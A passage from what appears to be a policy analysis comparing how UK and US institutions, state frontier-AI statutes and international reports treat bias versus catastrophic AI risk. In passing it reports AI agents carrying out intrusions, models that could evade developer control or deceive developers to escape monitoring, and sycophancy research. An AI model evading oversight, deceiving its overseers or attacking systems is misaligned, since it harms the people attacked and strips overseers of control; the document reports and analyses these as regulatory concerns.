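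Kyle also told Parliament that the institute's work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Nobody had asked it to decide that, because the plan was to measure bias in models, as the paired-résumé studies do. A tester does have to choose a measure, and people disagree about which measures are fair. But the institute also has to make contestable choices about weapons, such as how much help with a virus is too much.

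Meyer read the change as part of a British strategy of following President Trump. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The US government later also removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Kyle instead cited national security and what the public expected of such a body. The timing fits Meyer's explanation but doesn't prove it.

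### What changed in the work

After the change, the institute published a research agenda with six risk areas, which are listed in Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*. Four are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The other two, societal resilience and human influence, continue much of the old work on societal impacts. The institute defines societal resilience as covering risks that emerge as frontier AI is deployed widely and interacts with "economic and societal structures". A biased model used in thousands of hiring decisions would fit that definition, so the agenda as worded could still cover bias, which ministers had excluded.

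| Subject | Founding plan, November 2023 | Research agenda after the change | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Societal impacts | Not named | Not among the research areas on the institute's website in late 2026 |
| Persuasion | Dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | Human influence | Study in the journal *Science*, December 2025 |
| Emotional effects | Societal impacts | Human influence | Survey on AI companionship |
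| Cyberattacks | Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse | Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2026 |
| Other crime | Not a separate area | Criminal misuse | New team, still recruiting in July 2025 |
| Loss of control | Its own area | Autonomous systems | Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 |

The studies of how AI influences people began before the change and continued after it. In September 2024 the AI Security Institute, under its old name, published research on whether people want AI to be more human-like. A year later it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in December 2025 the experiments on persuasion appeared in *Science*. In April 2026 the institute published work on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

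The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 as its first public analysis of two years of testing, also covers persuasion and emotional dependence. According to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, larger models were more persuasive, and developers could increase the effect with targeted post-training. The factors that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Yet in real-world settings, using a chatbot may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does. These findings are compatible because a voter who looks something up is usually not talking to a model that someone has tuned to persuade.

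The AI Security Institute studied emotional dependence by surveying 2,028 people about using AI for companionship, emotional support and social interaction. It also examined posts in an online community for users of CharacterAI, a companion app. Negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. These posts are weak evidence about ordinary users, since people who join such a community and post during an outage are probably among the most attached.

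The institute has stronger evidence from experiments. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes the institute's studies of nearly 100,000 participants. In the studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Participants became most attached to companions that were moderately relationship-seeking.

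Loneliness and attachment to a chatbot are very different from the weapons and crimes in Kyle's letter, so the institute's work remained broader than its new name suggests. It seems to have dropped bias while continuing to study other social harms. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence alongside cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour as subjects of government testing, but does not mention bias.

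In July 2025, five months after Kyle's announcement, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its new work on criminal misuse, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explained that criminals were already using AI for impersonation scams and cybercrime.

### Who looks after bias now

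The two programmes that Kyle named do a different job from the institute, and neither gave a public body the task of testing each new frontier model for bias before its release. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition that supported the development of remedies for bias, and it had already chosen its winners in 2024. AI assurance means checking and demonstrating that an AI system works as it should, and much of it depends on tools and services from private companies. Both can help an employer that wants a fairer hiring tool.

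This gap was the main objection in February 2025. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, argued that if the government ignored the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet companies.

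Nineteen months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached conclusions that largely support Birtwistle. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), it described existing law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body co-ordinates them. The committee had heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

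The committee also criticised AI developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. Bias in the underlying model can thus leave British toolmakers and employers in the same position as those in the EU. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the rules, and for legislation covering the whole supply chain.

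Some of the committee's examples, such as profiling prisoners, need not involve a frontier model, so bias testing by the institute would not have caught them all, even under its founding remit. The committee's evidence supports better regulation of deployers at least as strongly as it supports testing of frontier models.

The government's evidence to the inquiry shows how much it relies on the institute. According to a UK Parliament transcript, its witness told the committee that the first building block of public trust was public sector capability, "not least through the AI Security Institute". But the institute does not focus on equality and non-discrimination, which were among the rights the committee was most concerned about.

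The government had until 14 November to respond to the committee. It had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the letter, campaigners and experts accused the government of an approach that "systematically overlooks" human rights. A late reply is modest evidence for such a broad charge, though the removal of bias from the institute's remit also supports it.

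### The argument from institutional focus

One reason to keep bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit is that specialist staff are scarce. By late 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and every month they spend on something else delays that work.

But a bias test needs different skills, and the institute already employs people who run large studies of human behaviour. The computing is also cheap. The hiring study described earlier gave each model 48,048 résumés. If each took 1,000 tokens to process at a price of $5 per million tokens (both invented figures), the cost would be

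48,048 × 1,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $240.

Designing a test that resembles real hiring and interpreting the results takes more resources, mainly time. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to keep a bias team small, but not to go without one.

The institute has a clearer advantage in tests that require classified information. A university can test a chatbot for bias with paired résumés, but it cannot use classified knowledge to check a model's advice on weapons. If public money is limited, the institute should start with the tests that only it can run.

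The institute has another advantage, though, which also applies to bias. AI companies let it test leading models before release, while most outside researchers have to wait until the public can use them. By then, employers may have built the model into hiring tools. The institute's persuasion studies also weaken the argument from secrecy, because universities could do much of that work without classified information.

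A clear mandate might make the institute more effective by telling ministers and companies what to expect from it. The institute has certainly become influential. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, used its tests to show how quickly cyber capabilities were growing. The length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which amounts to an increase of

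2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times a year.

The most recent models had substantially exceeded even that trend. However, the institute had been testing models since 2023, and it kept its research on social effects after bias was removed from its remit. Its influence comes more from its expertise, its access and the speed of the technology than from any traceable effect of that change.

The political argument for removing bias from the remit is that parties disagree about what fair treatment requires, while almost everyone wants to stop a chatbot from helping to make a nerve agent. An institute that publishes findings on bias could become a target for any party that dislikes them. The institute also depends on American companies, which could stop co-operating if their government objected to its work.

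Events give this argument some support. The institute survived a change of governing party and later a change of prime minister. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, praised it and credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it. But if the government did drop bias to please Washington, as Meyer suggested, the institute kept its political support partly by giving way to political pressure. A future government could remove another unwelcome subject in the same way. Legal independence would protect the institute's work more reliably than a shorter list of topics.

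### Guardrails for growth

The institute's reliance on voluntary co-operation was a central concern of MPs in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute's work but warned that it had no guaranteed access to models before release. Companies did not have to tell it about incidents, or act if its assessment of a model differed from their own.

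The committee identified ten gaps in British rules for AI safety. It put first the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That decision would affect much else on the list. For example, the MPs proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty would not help a rejected job applicant if harm meant mass casualties and large-scale damage, but it could require developers to test for unlawful discrimination if the definition included it.

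Most of the other gaps concern control over powerful models. The committee found that the UK lacked legal powers to access models and halt their deployment. It also found insufficient controls on training and internal use, and inadequate safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. It wanted independent checks, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The gap in liability and redress is the one most relevant to people harmed by bias, who may need compensation even if the model poses no threat to life.

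The committee treated digital rights in a separate chapter. It recommended a framework of protections and remedies as one of five "distinct but interlocking approaches", alongside targeted regulation of known risks, the duty to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It considered none of them sufficient alone and wanted the government to explain how they would work together. This is a compromise between a single framework and separate ones, with different legal tools under one strategy. The text still favours frontier safety, with fourteen pages on the ten gaps and two on digital rights.

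If the institute had a legal right of access to models, a company could no longer shut it out over a finding on bias. The government would then have less reason to keep bias out of the institute's remit, though staff and classified knowledge would still be scarce.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI on 30 November 2026, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. The UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

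1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with uses in science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

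The proposal followed a letter from the institute dated the previous day. Burnham quoted the letter at a hearing, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the UK's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

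The Compact is therefore mainly about loss of control and misuse. The announcement does not mention bias, discrimination or misinformation. The fourth guardrail sounds broad enough to include them, but Burnham told the committee it was about maximising AI's benefits and keeping models away from people who would abuse them.

The second and third guardrails could still apply to social harms, because they require openness and independent checks without specifying which risks developers must disclose. Whether they do will depend largely on the international standards that the institute will publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute is unlikely to propose a standard for measuring bias, because its remit excludes bias, but other governments could ask for one during the negotiations.

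The UK government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The human rights committee's proposal for an AI bill covering discrimination may therefore have to wait for the outcome of talks about other harms.

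## US law: from one executive order to statutes on catastrophe

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered both biased hiring tools and biological weapons. Three years later, the American statutes written for frontier AI cover only catastrophes. Other laws deal with discrimination by AI, and they mostly bind employers, lenders and the companies that supply them.

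### Two tracks in one order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) names both kinds of harm in a single sentence of its first paragraph, which warns of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers and risks to national security. However, its instructions to government departments address the two kinds separately.

The reporting track covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers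 to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote testing guidance, those results had to include any from tests for biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order's civil rights provisions covered uses of AI, regardless of model size. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI to hire. The health department had 180 days to plan for automated decisions about public benefits, including checks for unjust refusals and appeals to a human reviewer. The housing department also had 180 days to explain how software that screens tenants could break the law. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer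 Financial Protection Bureau, to act.

The two tracks differed in legal force as well as subject. Developers had to report to the government, while the civil rights instructions bound government departments, which mostly had to produce plans and guidance. An employer's duty not to discriminate still came from older laws. The interim rules did not require a developer to report racial bias it found in its largest model.

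NIST's guidance could have connected the tracks by making some bias results reportable. Developers had to report the results of "red-teaming", which the order defined as adversarial testing for flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". In July 2024 NIST published a profile of generative AI that put weapons information, invented facts and harmful bias on one list of 12 risks, but companies were free to ignore it.

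Putting both tracks in one executive order also made them easy to cancel. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one entry in a longer list. The revocation removed the legal basis for both tracks at once, whereas Congress would have had to vote to repeal a statute on either subject.

### How "bias" changed its meaning

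Three days later Trump signed a replacement (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review every policy and regulation that had come out of Biden's order, and it called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order had used bias to mean that a system treated people worse because of characteristics such as race or disability, whereas Trump's used it to mean that a model's answers favoured a political outlook.

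The administration developed this meaning in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set truthfulness and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. One of the order's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

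The federal testing centre changed in the same direction. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models. That September CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Unlike Britain's institute, which stopped focusing on bias, CAISI measures a kind of bias that its founders had not emphasised.

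A tester can adapt the paired-résumé method to political bias by asking a model to do the same thing for each party, such as write a poem praising its leader, and counting the refusals. People disagree about which differences matter, and sometimes about whether correcting one kind of bias creates the other.

In another order in December 2025, Trump argued that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. This can happen if one group of applicants has less relevant experience, because a tool that must select both groups at equal rates will have to misstate somebody's qualifications. But the argument does not apply to paired résumés, which are identical except for the name. A gap in how a model rates them cannot reflect a difference in qualifications, so closing it makes the model more accurate.

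An executive order of April 2025 affected enforcement more directly. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. Most cases of biased software fall into this category, because nobody programmed the software to discriminate. The order didn't repeal the underlying statutes, so applicants like Derek Mobley can still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government.

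### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

With no federal statute in place, the states wrote their own rules for frontier models. California had tried first in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He signed its lighter successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is built around the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to harm that meets all of these conditions:

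To count as catastrophic, a single incident must involve listed conduct by the model and either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

The statute lists three kinds of conduct:

1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
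3. evading the control of its developer or user

These are close to the three examples in Biden's order. State law thus keeps the broad outline of the revoked order's reporting requirements, but SB 53 has no counterpart to the order's civil rights provisions.

Summaries of the definition are often slightly wrong. California's statute requires both a large harm and conduct on its list, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty and damage threshold as one of four alternatives, alongside weapons assistance, crime and loss of control. On that reading, any model that evaded its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if the damage was trivial. The California and New York statutes name "theft by false pretense", which is narrower than fraud in general, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes fraud in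 the list of crimes.

SB 53 also excludes some risks. It does not count risk from a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover lawful military use. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

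The definition determines what developers must disclose. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their assessments before releasing a new frontier model. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They may not make misleading statements about any of this. But the statute does not forbid them to release a dangerous model if they have described the danger and followed their own framework.

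Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which require far less harm than 50 casualties. One injury is enough if it is caused by loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The four Claude intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because the company reported no injuries and said the models did not conceal what they were doing. A discriminatory result is never a critical safety incident under this law, whatever its scale.

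### New York and Illinois

New York passed a somewhat different law and then largely adopted California's. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally concerned "critical harm", meaning that at least 100 people were killed or badly hurt, or that the damage reached $1 billion. It forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments of March 2026 removed this prohibition and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now defines catastrophic risk in the same words as California's law.

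Illinois used the definition again in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the yearly audit that New York had dropped. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit checks compliance with the law's requirements on catastrophic risk, so it doesn't bring bias back into the law either.

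| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Harm covered | Catastrophic risk | Same definition | Same definition |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
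| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Three invented events

The definition is easier to judge when applied to particular cases. In the first, an AI agent breaks into 400 companies and causes $3 million of damage at each, or $1.2 billion in all. In the second, a biased lending model costs 200,000 people $10,000 each:

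200,000 × $10,000 = $2 billion.

In the third, a campaign uses a frontier model to fabricate a video of its opponent, and the video changes the election result.

| Event | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, $1.2 billion | Yes, if over $1 billion is property loss | Probably, if it is one operation | Yes, if no human meaningfully oversees it | Yes, on these conditions |
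| Biased lending, $2 billion | Possibly | Doubtful | No | No |
| Election video | No | Probably | No | No |

SB 53 was written for events like this cyberattack, but whether the attack qualifies depends partly on what counts as property. Suppose $900 million of the damage is stolen money and destroyed data, and the other $300 million is sales lost while the computers were down. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the data should qualify. If a court decided that lost sales were not property, the total would fall to $900 million and the attack would miss the threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have made it harder to argue that lost sales don't count.

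Human involvement matters more, because SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human supervision. If criminals chose the targets and approved the agent's main steps, the attack would not count as catastrophic under that clause, even if it did the same damage as an unsupervised one. It could still qualify if the agent escaped the criminals' control and spread further than they intended. For weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, the statute covers help given to a human. A person who directs an AI cyberattack still commits a crime, but SB 53 does not require the developer to plan for that attack.

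The lending model costs its victims more than the cyberattack does, but it fails the statute's test for a different reason. Unfair lending is not on the list of conduct. Nobody attacked a computer, and theft by false pretense requires deliberate deception, which a biased credit score does not involve. The case would therefore fail even if the damage were $200 billion. The bank's 200,000 decisions, perhaps made over several years, also may not count as a "single incident", a term the statute does not define. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft that also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which fits a long series of decisions much better. But that draft required a "dangerous capability", so the lending model would probably have failed there as well. The model may also be a small one built only for credit scoring, in which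 case the law does not apply to it.

The election video kills nobody and destroys no property, and a human directed the work. If riots followed and 60 people died, the casualty count would be high enough, but the model would still not have done anything on the list. In the European Union, a developer that signed the Code of Practice would have to assess its model for this sort of campaign, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks.

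A developer has to apply the definition before any of these events happens, so it must judge whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". The statute sets no probability above which a risk is material. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model will carry out an unsupervised attack causing a billion dollars in damage, it has to decide for itself whether its framework must cover that risk.

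### Who has to prevent discrimination

The states that passed these laws regulate discrimination by AI in separate laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which concern bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. Those laws and proposals mainly place duties on companies that use AI to make decisions about people.

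An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these decisions. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They cover employers and their agents, which can include a software supplier that screens applicants for an employer, and require employers to keep records for four years.

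New York's best-known rule is a city law. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent bias audit from the past year before using an automated tool to select candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For the tool in the earlier example, which approves 42% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is

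40 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.95.

Employers must publish such ratios, but the law sets no minimum. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this tool would attract little attention despite the extra rejections.

Colorado went furthest. As signed in May 2024, its AI Act required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care, so it would have applied to the lending model whether or not it was a frontier model. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's known risks, and deployers had to assess its effects. After repeated attempts to rewrite the act, the legislature postponed its original start date of February 2026.

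In Colorado's act, "developer" means whoever makes the high-risk system, such as the lending software. The company that trained a general-purpose model underneath it is not necessarily responsible. American law therefore has the same gap as European law. The frontier laws bind the model's developer but do not cover bias, while the discrimination laws mostly bind companies further along the supply chain.

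The lending case also falls under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate. In November 2025, however, the federal consumer finance regulator proposed to stop applying the act to disparate impact. People harmed by an unintentionally biased model might then have to rely on state law.

### The case for a statute confined to catastrophe

A narrow statute gives companies and officials a definite standard to apply. After an incident, an investigator can count casualties and add up property losses, while "unfairness" has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. This advantage is smaller before an incident, when the law is supposed to prevent harm, because bias is then easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe. A developer can test in an afternoon whether a model scores paired résumés differently, but nobody can measure the chance that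 a new model will kill more than 50 people.

The narrow statute also affects few firms. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to large developers, and according to its findings, lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A rule against biased decisions has to cover thousands of employers, banks and landlords. This difference is a good reason to write two laws, since a framework designed for a company with a billion-dollar training run would overwhelm a small lender. But it doesn't justify exempting the largest developers from testing their models for bias, because that requirement would also apply to only a few firms.

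Free speech is a stronger reason for regulating misinformation separately from catastrophe. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. A month later a federal judge blocked most of another California law, which restricted deceptive AI-made election material. If SB 53 had required developers to report on false or hateful output, opponents could have used the same argument against it and delayed its rules on weapons. The argument is harder to apply to biased hiring, because hiring is conduct that governments have regulated for decades.

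The last advantage of such a statute is that it can pass. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Illinois's bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, called it a bipartisan way of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Colorado's discrimination law, by contrast, ran into trouble before it took effect.

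The choice of harms may not explain the votes. SB 1047 was also about catastrophes, and Newsom vetoed it. New York's law concerned catastrophes from the start, yet it lost its ban on dangerous releases. The laws that lasted cover a narrow set of harms, but they also impose light requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A disclosure law that included bias might have passed just as easily, but nobody has tried one for frontier models in these states.

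### The case against it

The main objection is that, in the lending example, a harm of $2 billion spread over 200,000 people does not count, while an attack costing just over $1 billion does. Victims also find small losses harder to notice, so they are less likely to sue.

To cover unfair lending, lawmakers would need to add discrimination to the statute's list of conduct and write a separate test for harms that build up, perhaps based on the number of people affected in a year. Removing the casualty and damage thresholds would not be enough, because the list excludes unfair lending and the harm must come from a single incident. With both changes, the statute would contain two sets of definitions and duties, which raises the question of what it would gain over two statutes. One possible gain is that a single regulator would see a developer's test results for both kinds of harm.

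The number 50 also looks arbitrary. A model's unsupervised attack on a hospital would meet the threshold if it seriously injured 51 patients, but not if it injured 50. Forty separate attacks that each injured 50 people could hurt 2,000 in total without any of them counting. The drafting history supports the critics, because California's figure fell from 100 to 50 between drafts and New York's fell similarly, while the damage figure stayed at $1 billion.

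This objection is weaker than it looks, because every legal threshold, like a speed limit, puts almost identical cases on opposite sides. A developer trying to prevent an attack that injures 51 people will take the same precautions as one trying to prevent 50 injuries. The lower trigger for critical safety incidents also covers some smaller events. A threshold is a serious problem only if it excludes a whole category of harm, and in these laws the list of conduct, rather than the threshold, excludes whole categories.

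The defence of the list is that other laws cover what it leaves out. That argument was more convincing in 2023, when one federal policy addressed both kinds of harm. Since then, federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact and Colorado has delayed its act. A state that leaves discrimination out of its frontier law now depends more on its own civil rights law, and protection varies from state to state.

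### The federal proposals of 2026

The main proposals in Congress follow the states in concentrating on dangerous models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for language on containing AI systems in August, after OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this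 Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were competing by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Trahan, a Democrat, had cosponsored the original FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act had backers from both parties. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before the release of an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities.

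The three bills therefore differ much more in the strength of their controls than in the harms they address. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security as the reasons for SAFE, and does not mention discrimination or misinformation.

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and this clause might reach further than its sponsors intend. A rejected borrower is a third party, and bias is usually unintended, so a lawyer could argue that the clause covers an unfair loan refusal. The argument would probably fail if the final text limits "actions" to what an agent does on its own, such as the intrusions that prompted the bill. If the text leaves the word undefined, courts may have to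 decide.

The Great American AI Act, another draft, uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, which by itself would exclude most specialised lending and hiring models. For people harmed by such models, the definition of catastrophe matters less than pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, as Cooley's lawyers noted at the time. In June Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A clause limited to frontier models would leave the Illinois and Colorado discrimination laws in force, but one covering all AI laws could suspend them without replacing them. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

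Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft. This dispute was again about how firmly to control dangerous models, and a revision that satisfied these critics would not necessarily address bias.

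Consumer and civic groups have joined the campaign for such controls. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed a letter to Senate leaders, published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), alongside organisations that work on extreme risks. The signatories asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. The letter mentions protections for children who use chatbots as a further measure for Congress to consider, but does not mention discrimination.

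Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a broader framework. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". It is an outline rather than a bill, so it doesn't yet specify who would have to prevent which harms. Cantwell may have more influence over those details from January 2027, when Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress.

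## The International AI Safety Report and China's framework: broad lists of risk

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out any harm that is too small or that comes from conduct not on their lists. Two widely used reference documents, the International AI Safety Report and China's AI Safety Governance Framework, cover harms of every size and sort them mainly by how they arise. An international group of scientists writes the report, which the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support, and a Chinese standards committee writes the framework. Both documents originally listed bias and loss of control together. The scientists removed bias from their list in 2026, but the Chinese committee kept it.

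### The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report

An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and the first full one, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks
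- malfunctions: unreliable answers, bias and loss of control
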